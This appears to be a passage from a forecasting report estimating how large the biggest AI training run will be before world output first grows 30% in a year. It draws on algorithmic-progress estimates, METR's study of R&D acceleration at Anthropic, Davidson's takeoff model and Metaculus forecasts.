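| 3 | 4.5 years, 7 × 10²⁹ | 5.6 years, 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 6 | 3.6 years, 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 4.2 years, 5 × 10²⁸ |
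| 16 | 2.8 years, 4 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 years, 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 60 | 2.1 years, 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.4 years, 7 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch AI's range for yearly algorithmic progress runs from a factor of 1, meaning no progress, to a factor of 50. If training compute grows fivefold a year, going from the bottom of that range to the top lowers the compute used at the crossing from 10³² to 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude, but brings the date forward by only about five years.

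Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute gives a rough check. If some of its 2026 models matched or beat Grok 4 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, they used under a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which suggests at least a fivefold gain in training efficiency within about a year. But xAI may have trained Grok 4 inefficiently, in which case part of that gain reflects a gap between the two companies that already existed in 2025.

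### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The best-informed outside evidence about recent progress comes from METR, whose researchers studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the newsletter thezvi, they received figures on algorithmic efficiency and compute use in pretraining and reinforcement learning, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 staff members.

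METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

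That leaves better algorithms, in the broad sense that includes data and training tasks, as the natural explanation. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. METR thinks other causes also played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

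A doubled rate of progress doesn't mean that a has doubled. Suppose the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. With g = 5 and a = 3, effective compute used to grow 15-fold a year. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute must now grow by a factor of

15^1.9 ≈ 172

a year. If actual compute still grows fivefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 34. The ends of METR's interval, 1.5 and 2.8, give about 12 and 390. If a stayed at 34, the crossing in the example would come after 2.4 years at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

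There are good reasons not to use 34 in a forecast. The index is made up of tasks that are easy to check, and reinforcement learning improves performance most readily on such tasks. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. A transformative system would also need to do work that is hard to check, where progress could be slower.

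Outsiders can't examine the more direct evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. However, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, described gains in compute efficiency as "one very large component" of the acceleration of AI research.

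OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Converting this to effective compute requires the constants of the loss curve, which are unknown. If there is no floor and the exponent α is 0.05, a fall of 0.022 from a loss of 0.90 takes 1.6 times as much effective compute, and a fall of 0.156 takes 45 times as much. If α is 0.1, the larger fall takes about 7 times as much. A floor above zero would raise these figures. They reflect larger training runs as well as better methods, so a must have been lower if OpenAI also increased its pretraining compute that year. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph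 is an artefact of how the company measured loss, though thezvi doubts this.

Algorithmic progress could speed up again. OpenAI attributes only a smaller part of its acceleration to automation, but reports that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems just as suddenly. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in that finding.

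In the best-guess scenario of Davidson's simulation, increasing effective compute by four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years with human effort alone and about 5 when AI helps with research and raises investment. This implies that a will rise as models improve. If a is treated as constant, it should therefore be an average over the whole period up to the crossing, including any years of heavy automation near the end.

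A range of 3 to 10 seems reasonable for that average. The lower end is the long-run rate for pretraining, and the upper end allows for the recent acceleration without assuming that gains on easily checked tasks extend to all tasks. With fivefold growth in compute, the crossing in the example falls between 8 × 10²⁸ and 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### Gains that depend on scale

The crossing formula treats each algorithmic gain as a fixed multiplier, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small run also halves it for a huge one. But Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that help little or even do harm at small scale and become more valuable as training compute grows. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the mixture-of-experts design might save a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If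 the saving kept growing at the same rate per order of magnitude of compute, it would reach a factor of about 11 at 10²⁹.

Experiments suggest that the effect is real and large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the work by Ho's group implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured the loss in efficiency. These innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others they looked up in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

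Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers. The advantage of transformers grew with compute, so experiments on small models had understated it. After allowing for this, Gundlach's group could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold. The gains from many of the other innovations they tested depended little on scale, so the fixed multiplier works fairly well for some methods, but it is a poor approximation for the switch to transformers, which mattered most.

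The result makes any single value of a hard to justify. Small experiments can understate how much compute a new method will save in the largest run. A trend fitted to historical data has a different weakness. Models grew while algorithms improved, so some of the apparent yearly progress may have come from running the same methods at a larger scale, and that part would slow if compute growth slowed.

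Suppose, as an extreme case, that the apparent threefold gain each year came entirely from scale, while compute grew fivefold. If compute growth then fell to threefold, the apparent algorithmic gain would fall to 2.1-fold, as it does when a shortage of chips slows research. The crossing would stay at 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP and come after 6.6 years. If the gain didn't depend on scale, the crossing would come at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, after 5.6 years. The gain probably depends partly on scale, so slower growth in compute should lower the FLOP estimate by less than the simple formula suggests.

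Davidson examined the related question of whether AI could improve algorithms at an accelerating pace without more chips. Gains that depend on scale make this harder, since the scale would stop growing. But he thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Training compute changes little in that time, so most of the gain they record should come from new methods. This is his guess about how the companies work, and he asks them to publish the data that would test it.

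Dependence on scale also makes it harder to convert old compute requirements to newer algorithms. A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms assumes a scale at which nobody has tried those algorithms. If newer algorithms have their largest advantage at that scale, dividing by a rate of progress measured on much smaller models gives a modern requirement that is too high. Some newer algorithms may even provide abilities that the old ones could not have produced with any amount of compute, in which case there is no finite old requirement to convert. An estimate based on recent algorithms avoids much of this difficulty because it has to account for fewer years of progress.

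## From a capable system to rapid growth

The crossing-point formula gives the size of the largest run when developers can first train a transformative system, but the Metaculus question covers every run completed before the first year of rapid growth. In the example where the crossing comes in January 2030 at 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, if the largest run kept growing fivefold a year for two more years, the answer would rise to about 1.8 × 10³¹ FLOP.

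Rapid growth could also begin before anyone trains a system that can do all of the economy's work, if systems that can do only part of it raise output by 30% in a year. In that case, the largest training run before rapid growth would be smaller than the formula gives for full automation.

### How the Full Takeoff Model works

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model (2023) to simulate how AI, research and the economy affect each other. He divides the economy's cognitive work into tasks and weights each by its economic value in 2020. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do practically all of these tasks as well as a human professional.

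Each step of the simulation starts with the largest run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Training compute and software, meaning the efficiency of algorithms, together determine what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess is 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms and all of them at 10³⁶. The model's code calculates the rest of the curve, with 5% at about 4 × 10³⁰ and 50% at about 5 × 10³³. The largest run at the end of 2026, equivalent to at most about 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, would be enough for a few percent of tasks at best.

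The evidence for the 10,000-fold gap between 20% and 100% is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Evidence from brain size suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger human brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points, so by a very bold extrapolation, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points. The gap would then be only one or two orders of magnitude. Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude and considers anything from one to eight plausible.

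Next, automation raises output. Suppose AI takes over a fraction x of all tasks and the people who did them move to the remaining ones. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour. If AI keeps up on its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor. If AI labour is so plentiful that its tasks never hold anything up, output rises further, until the scarce human tasks limit it. With Davidson's guess about how well more of one task can make up for less of another, output is multiplied by something between

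1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks would multiply output by 1.25 to 1.95, and automating half would multiply it by 2 to 8.

Research speeds up for the same reason. Davidson estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of spending on software research produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. A richer economy also has more to spend on training. Once AI can do 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential, and the largest run's share of the world's computing triples each year until it reaches a cap. The improved software, cheaper chips and larger budget give the next run more effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

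Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs. The median time from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years. A tenth of the simulations took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5, counting only those that reached full automation by 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly longer median of 3.6 years. Both figures are for what AI could readily automate, meaning that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them, which they may not do.

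The simulations also give doubling times for gross world product, which convert to yearly growth rates.

| Years before full automation becomes possible | Median doubling time of output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 170% |

In the median simulation, rapid economic growth begins about two years before AI can do everything. If the largest training run were growing fivefold a year, it would be a twenty-fifth as large when rapid growth begins as at full automation. Davidson warns that the simulated economic growth rates are too high because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

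A smaller run might also be enough if developers use more compute to run the finished model. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as a 30-fold increase in model size did. Davidson thinks this kind of substitution could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

### Faster inputs and disputed assumptions

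In the original interactive version of the model, the effective compute of the largest run grew about 2.5-fold a year. A later revision instead used Epoch AI's measurements, in which actual compute grew fourfold to fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold, for a total of about 12-fold. This faster growth cuts the time needed to cross the 10,000-fold gap from ten years to 3.7, even if AI does nothing to speed up research.

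The new, faster growth rates moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The revision also lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ effective FLOP to 2 × 10³², and the two changes together moved the date to late 2028. The faster growth rates have much better support than the lower requirement, which rests on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Nobody had measured that share, and the revision gave a range of 1 to 10%.

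Davidson varied one input at a time to see which most affected the speed of the transition. The compute requirement for AGI mattered most, followed by the size of the gap, and then by how much research speeds up when the number of researchers doubles and how much software improves with more research. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033 and the time to cross the gap fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled the software feedback separately, and they too had to choose values for the returns to research and for how much less productive research becomes when done in parallel.

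A critic who examined the code found that, oddly, assuming the hardest tasks need more compute can lower the compute needed for the easiest ones. If a forecaster raises his estimate for the hardest tasks 1,000-fold but leaves his estimate for 20% automation unchanged, the code lowers the threshold for 5% automation about twelvefold, and investors recognize AI's potential roughly two and a half years earlier. Davidson replies that if tasks' compute requirements vary widely above the 20% mark, they probably vary widely below it too.

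The same critic disputes one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given AGI requirement, AGI arrives earlier if the transition is slower. This happens in the model because weaker systems start helping with research sooner. But whatever slows the transition in reality, such as difficulty fitting AI into existing work, might also make AI less useful to researchers. When the critic changed the inputs to reflect this, AGI arrived later when the transition was slower.

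The economy also creates new tasks, but the model's list of tasks is fixed. If people moved into new work that AI does badly, growth would be slower than the simulations show, even after every task of 2020 had been automated. The model is useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies, but it provides little evidence that they are right.

### Why copied labour could bring 30% growth

An economy can build machines much faster than it can raise workers. As machines accumulate, each new one adds less to output because there are fewer people to work with it. If AI and robots could do the work, investors could add labour as well as machinery, and doubling both would roughly double output. Growth would then be limited mainly by how quickly investment pays for itself:

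growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

As a rough illustration, suppose the world invests 25% of its output, capital is worth three years of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then about 3%. For growth to reach 30% with the same rates of investment and wear, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 a year, about four times as much as now. If people invested half of output, 70 cents would be enough. Chips wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, so the required output per dollar would be higher.

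Copies of an AI that does research could raise output per dollar further by inventing better technology. Davidson notes that growth models strongly tend to predict much faster growth when AI automates both production and research. In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu also found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they concluded that high confidence was unwarranted.

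The number of copies depends on how many chips are available, so the speed of growth depends on the compute requirement. A training run of 10³⁶ FLOP that lasts 10⁷ seconds needs 10²⁹ FLOP/s. If one AGI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to work at human speed, the same chips could run 10 trillion of them. The chips used for an equally long run of 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP could run only 7 million, or 70 million at Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. If that run used a twentieth of the world's AI chips, the total supply could run 140 million to 1.4 billion. Better algorithms would raise these numbers. Still, a low requirement could mean a longer wait between the first capable system and rapid growth, because companies would have to build more chips before AI could do much of the world's work.

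A single year of rapid growth is easier to reach than a decade of it. Under Davidson's simplified formula, automating 23% of tasks within a year, starting from none, would raise output by 30%, even if AI only matched human output on those tasks. With unlimited AI labour, automating 8% would be enough. But companies would have to deploy the systems that quickly, and the displaced workers would have to find equally productive jobs.

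### Why growth might stay below 30%

If half of all tasks cannot be automated, AI can multiply output by at most eight in Davidson's simplified formula. An eightfold increase over ten years is growth of 23% a year. Physical capital may be an even tighter limit. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional machines or buildings would raise output only about sixfold, while speeding up hardware research 100-fold. A sixfold increase that took longer than seven years would average less than 30% a year. Output could eventually rise much further as companies built more factories and robots, but building them would take time.

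Regulation and customers' distrust would slow AI adoption more in some industries than in others. Davidson doesn't expect long delays in AI research or chip production, because those industries deal less with the public. If AI quickly improves chips and algorithms while hospitals, schools and builders adopt it slowly, the compute used in the largest training run could grow a great deal before world output does.

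Economists mostly expect adoption to be slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 highly accurate forecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. It included a scenario of rapid progress in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecast for US growth in 2050 was 2.5% a year, and only 3.5% (80% range 1 to 7%) assuming the scenario happened.

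They argued that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. They also said an ageing population and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

The forecasts are annualised rates for one country, so they could average out a single exceptional year, but the economists' reasons don't suggest that they expected one. Growth of 3.5% is hard to reconcile with robots that can do nearly all industrial work, unless companies take decades to adopt them. The historical comparisons with electricity and computers are also weaker than they look, because both still needed people to work with them. But slow adoption is a real possibility, and Davidson's simulations leave it out.

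Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive, so more progress in AI may not settle their disagreement.

Investment data suggest faster growth than most economists predict, though still less than 30% a year. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume that technology companies expect at least to break even on their data centres, and calculate how productive AI must become for them to do so. The investment projected up to 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. That alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. If further jumps of the same size followed, they could raise this to as much as 58 points, and expected long-run growth would be about 7% a year.

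A 58-point gain spread over four years adds about 12% a year to ordinary growth, so 30% growth in one year would require about half of the gain to come in that year. The method also assumes that the companies are right, and companies have overbuilt before. Wachter and Wachter also mention the possibility that physical production and intelligence depend on each other so much that growth from AI eventually stalls.

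### How long the delay might last

The usual figure comes from Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), a question about when, relative to AGI, world output will first be 25% higher than in every previous year. The median was 4.0 years in early 2025, 5.05 years on 4 June 2026 and 3.35 years on 21 July, when 69 people were forecasting. Any one of these figures is a rough guide, because the median has moved a lot and the number of forecasters is small.

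The wording is also confusing. Taken literally, a positive answer to "how many years before" means that rapid growth comes before AGI. Forecasters probably mean the opposite. The middle half of their answers in early 2025 ran from −1.9 to 14.8 years, and it is easier to imagine the economy taking 15 years to respond to AGI than growing by 25% some 15 years before it. On this reading, the forecast put more than a quarter of its probability on growth coming first, as it does in Davidson's median simulation.

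Other forecasts suggest a longer delay. In October 2024, the median answer to Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* was world growth of 9.3% a year. The middle half ran from 3.4% to 20.4%, which implies less than a one-in-four chance of growth above 30%. The question about the delay implied about a 75% chance of 25% growth within 15 years of AGI, while Metaculus forecasters in December 2024 gave a 59% chance of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI. These forecasts can't be combined exactly because they use different thresholds and definitions of AI and come from different people. But three to five years looks more like the delay if the economy responds well than a central estimate across all outcomes.

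Annual statistics add more delay. Suppose growth jumps from zero to slightly over 30% a year on 1 July 2032 and stays there. Average output in 2033 would be only about 26% higher than in 2032, because growth in the second half of 2032 had already raised that year's average. The first year above 30% would be 2034, so a run completed at any time up to the end of 2033 would count. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* partly avoids this delay by comparing single quarters with the highest quarter at least a year earlier. With a threshold of 30%, growth would pass that test in mid-2033.

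### What the delay does to the largest run

A delay of d years multiplies the largest run by gᵈ, where g is its yearly growth factor during the delay. The table uses three delays from the Metaculus question, including the upper quartile of 14.8 years, and adds a one-year delay for comparison.

| Delay | 5× a year | 2× a year | 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3.35 years | 220 | 10 | 4 |
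| 5.05 years | 3,400 | 33 | 8 |
| 14.8 years | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 28,000 | 400 |

The first column is unrealistic for all but short delays. If training compute started at 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in January 2030 and grew fivefold a year, the largest run five years later would use 2.4 × 10³³ FLOP. Even if chips kept improving at their recent rate, that run would cost nearly $60 trillion, about half of today's world output, and the economy would have to pay for it before rapid growth began. If compute only doubled each year, the run would use 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP and cost about $550 billion, which is still enormous but conceivable.

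Investment plans already point towards slower growth. Wachter and Wachter report that capital spending by the five largest builders of AI data centres is on course to double to $755 billion in 2026, and they estimate that it will rise 44% to $1,090 billion in 2027. If performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, the computing power bought that year would grow about 2.1-fold. If investment then stopped rising as a share of output, growth in computing power would fall towards 1.5-fold a year.

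A long delay will probably coincide with slow compute growth. If AI is useful enough to justify ever larger data centres, it should noticeably raise world output fairly soon. If it adds little to output for 15 years, investors will probably have stopped increasing their spending long before then. The likely range of multipliers is therefore narrower than the range in the table. A short delay with fast growth and a medium delay with slow growth can both give a factor of 5 to 10, and only a long delay gives a factor in the hundreds.

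Once a capable system existed, each chip could also earn more money by running copies of it, so a developer would give up more income by using chips to train a larger model. Competition might still force developers to train larger models, since customers would prefer a rival's better system. But if the first capable system is good enough for most work, developers could go several years without a larger training run while they build enough chips to put the system to use.

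## Putting a range on the answer

Combining the earlier steps takes four numbers: the size of the largest run so far, the gap between it and the compute requirement, the share of that gap that larger runs will close, and how much the largest run grows while the economy is slow to respond. On a scale of orders of magnitude, they combine as

log₁₀ FLOP = 26.7 + share × gap + delay

where 26.7 stands for Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. The values in the table are an illustration. They rest on judgement, and someone else could reasonably choose others.

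| Input | Central value | Standard deviation | Part of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, in orders of magnitude | 5.3 | 3 | 72% |
| Share closed by larger runs | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Growth during the delay, in orders of magnitude | 1.5 | 1 | 22% |

The central values give 26.7 + 0.6 × 5.3 + 1.5 ≈ 31.4, so the median is 10^31.4, or about 2.5 × 10³¹ FLOP. If the inputs are independent bell curves, the variance of the result is approximately

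(0.6 × 3)² + (5.3 × 0.1)² + 1² ≈ 4.5

and the standard deviation is 2.1 orders of magnitude. The middle 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, which is 2.7 orders here. The 80% range therefore runs from about 10^28.7 to 10^34.1 FLOP, or from 5 × 10²⁸ to 1.3 × 10³⁴.

Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the requirement. Reducing the standard deviation of the gap from 3 to 2 would narrow the 80% range from 5.4 orders of magnitude to 4.2, while halving the uncertainty about the delay would narrow it only to 5.0. Better measurements of Grok 4's training compute would hardly help. If the true value were 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the figure used here, the gap to the requirement would be five times larger, and the final estimate would fall by a factor of only 1.9.

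### Choosing the central values

The gap of 5.3 orders of magnitude corresponds to a requirement of 10³² FLOP with mid-2025 algorithms. The share of 0.6 corresponds to yearly growth of fivefold in compute and threefold in algorithmic progress. The delay of 1.5 orders is a 32-fold increase, or five years of doubling. All three values are towards the high end of what the evidence supports. The next table shows how the median changes with lower values.

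| Change | Median, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 × 10³¹ |
| Gap of 4.4, from the middle of the working range for the requirement | 7 × 10³⁰ |
| Share of 0.5, from fivefold progress in algorithms | 7 × 10³⁰ |
| Eightfold growth during the delay | 6 × 10³⁰ |
| All three changes | 6 × 10²⁹ |

None of these changes is extreme, but each alone lowers the median by a factor of about four, and together they lower it by a factor of about 40. The resulting median is still well inside the illustration's 80% range, so the range is a better guide than its midpoint.

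### Inputs that move together

The calculation treats the inputs as independent, which they probably aren't. If the requirement is high, developers will reach it late, after shortages of money and power have slowed compute growth, so each year of delay will add less to the estimate. If the gap and the delay have a correlation of −0.5, the 80% range narrows to between 2 × 10²⁹ and 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

But the correlation could also be positive. Some work may be hard to automate because people learn it through years of slow feedback. That would raise the training requirement and might also make companies slow to trust AI with the work. With a correlation of +0.5, the range widens to between about 1.5 × 10²⁸ and 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

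A limit on algorithmic progress would make the share depend on the size of the gap. Epoch AI's interactive model limits how efficient algorithms can become, using a range from an internal poll, and progress slows to zero as algorithms near that limit. If algorithms could improve only another 1,000-fold, they would close at most three orders of magnitude of the gap. If the gap were ten orders, larger runs would have to close at least seven, rather than the six implied by a share of 0.6. Such a limit lengthens the upper tail of the estimate.

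### Floors and ceilings

A bell curve can give some probability to impossible answers. The one in the illustration gives a 1.4% chance that the largest run is below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but xAI has already completed a run of that size. Moving that 1.4% up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't change the median.

The floor will matter more as developers train larger models. If someone completes a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 and the economy is still growing normally, that rules out the lowest 16% of the distribution and leaves a median of about 7 × 10³¹ FLOP.

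The range has no equally firm ceiling, but cost makes the top of it implausible at early dates. A run of 10³⁴ FLOP would cost nearly $1,800 trillion at end-of-2030 prices. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the same run would cost about $600 billion by the end of 2050. The largest runs in the range are therefore plausible mainly if rapid growth comes around the middle of the century or later.

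### If rapid growth never comes

The distribution is conditional on a year of rapid growth, and forecasters disagree widely about how likely that is. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 58% chance within 15 years of human-level AI. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) were far more sceptical. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the tournament's superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave a median chance of 3% that world output would exceed its earlier peak by even 15% in any year before 2100. The tournament's experts gave 10%.

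A low probability of rapid growth changes the FLOP estimate only if that probability depends on how much compute is required. For example, suppose the chance of rapid growth is 60% if the requirement is in the lower half of its distribution and 30% if it is in the upper half, perhaps because investors give up during a long wait. Two thirds of the futures with rapid growth then have a requirement in the lower half, and the median falls from 2.5 × 10³¹ to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

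### The Metaculus estimates

The Metaculus question on the largest run before rapid growth has produced very different medians within a year.

| Date | Forecasters | Median, in FLOP | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7 | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 6.9 × 10²⁷ to 1.6 × 10³¹ |
| February 2026 | 7 | 3.7 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ to 9.3 × 10³¹ |
| June 2026 | 8 | 5.5 × 10³⁰ | 4.1 × 10²⁸ to 1.1 × 10³⁹ |
| July 2026 | 9 | 1.9 × 10³⁰ | |

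Between February and June 2026, the Metaculus question gained one forecaster, and the 75th percentile of the forecasts rose about ten-million-fold. A very high estimate from the new forecaster could have caused much of that rise, though others may have revised their estimates too. By July the question had gained another forecaster, and the median had fallen by nearly two thirds.

With so few forecasters, swings like these are weak evidence about the world. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, a simple median of eight randomly chosen forecasters has a standard error of about 0.9 orders of magnitude, or a factor of eight either way. Real forecasters choose which questions to answer and can see the existing median, so they aren't a random or independent sample.

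In July 2025, Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%, how many* (2023) also still had 3% of its probability on answers below 10²⁵ FLOP, which GPT-4 had ruled out by passing that level more than two years earlier. The question opened before GPT-4's release, so some forecasters may not have updated their old forecasts.

The July 2026 median of 1.9 × 10³⁰ is about a thirteenth of the illustration's median and well within its 80% range. This is weak evidence that the illustration isn't absurd, but nine forecasters are too few to show which median is better.

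### Do the dates fit?

A compute forecast and a date together imply a growth rate, which gives a check on both. In June 2026, Metaculus' median date for transformative AI was June 2039. That is 13.9 years after Grok 4, so reaching 1.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP by then would require growth of

(1.9 × 10³⁰ / 5 × 10²⁶)^(1/13.9) ≈ 1.8

times a year. Fivefold growth over the same period would give about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, more than a million times as much.

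Growth of 1.8 times a year looks too slow. Better chips alone would contribute a factor of 1.49 a year, so spending on the largest run would rise by only about 20% a year. That run would cost roughly $10 billion in 2039, but Anthropic was already spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in 2026. Growth of five times a year for 14 years is even less believable, because no economy growing at an ordinary rate could pay for the resulting run.

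The date may also refer to a different event. Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) doesn't mention economic growth in its title, and anyone using it should check how its rules define "transformative". Longterm Wiki, a reference site that stores a copy of the question, describes transformative AI as technology that compresses decades of scientific progress into years. That description comes from an automatically generated summary, so it doesn't establish how Metaculus defines the term, but AI could meet it well before world output grew by 30% in a year.

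Forecasters treat the two events differently. When the median on Metaculus's transformative AI question was May 2042, the median on its question with an explicit output threshold was January 2055. If the largest run reached 1.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2055, training compute would grow by a factor of only 1.3 a year until then. Chips have been improving faster than that, so developers would have to spend less on their largest run each year. If they kept spending constant, the largest run would reach about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2055.

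This may not be the view of any one forecaster, since about 170 people answered the question on transformative AI, 114 answered the one on output, and nine answered the one on compute. The date questions also allow for a very late arrival or none. In the 2025 forecast for transformative AI, 11.7% of the probability was after 2100, and leaving that out would move the median from late 2039 to about 2037. A compute estimate that assumes rapid growth should be paired with a date calculated this way.

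Even if the same people answered every question consistently, their medians might not combine. Imagine three equally likely futures:

| First year of rapid growth | Yearly growth in compute | Largest run before it, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5× | 3.5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2035 | 1.5× | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 2050 | 2× | 1.2 × 10³⁴ |

The median date is 2035 and the median growth rate is 2, which together give 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The median run is about ten times larger, at 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The future with the median date has a different growth rate from the median one, and the separate medians aren't enough to work out which date goes with which rate.

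Forecasts of the same event can also conflict. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 16% chance that output would exceed 130% of its previous peak in some year before 2043. On the separate date question, forecasters later gave a 25% chance of this happening by the end of 2035. Opinions may have changed in between, and only 37 people answered the first question. Similarly, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the second period includes the first.

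### Cotra and the tournament forecasters

Past forecasts of compute offer some evidence on how wide a range should be. The best-documented comparison is between the inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model and the XPT's answers to similar questions. The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

Cotra's 2020 report assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Grok 4 cost about $650 million at 2025 rental prices, so the assumption was too high by a factor of about 1.5. By 2022, Cotra had become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion by 2025. The superforecasters had two more years of evidence than the 2020 report, but their median was $35 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest run to date was already $60 million in 2023, according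 to Hadshar. A yearly question in Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* later resolved at $178 million, within its forecasters' middle range of $60 million to $214 million.

The superforecasters mostly applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Some thought costs had stopped rising at around $10 million, and one team wrote that "the days of 'easy money' may be over". The same team expected a shortage of text to hold back training. It predicted that GPT-4 would not be significantly larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla, but GPT-4 took about 35 times as much compute.

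The accuracy of the price forecasts depends on how price is measured. The superforecasters expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024. Cotra's original report assumed 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2025, and she raised this to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, partly because large companies pay less than the listed rate. Hadshar judged in 2023, from Epoch AI's data, that both groups had been too pessimistic. But at 40% utilization and a little under $2 per chip-hour, which is roughly what OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025, a dollar buys about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. By that measure, the superforecasters were nearly right and Cotra's revision made her forecast worse.

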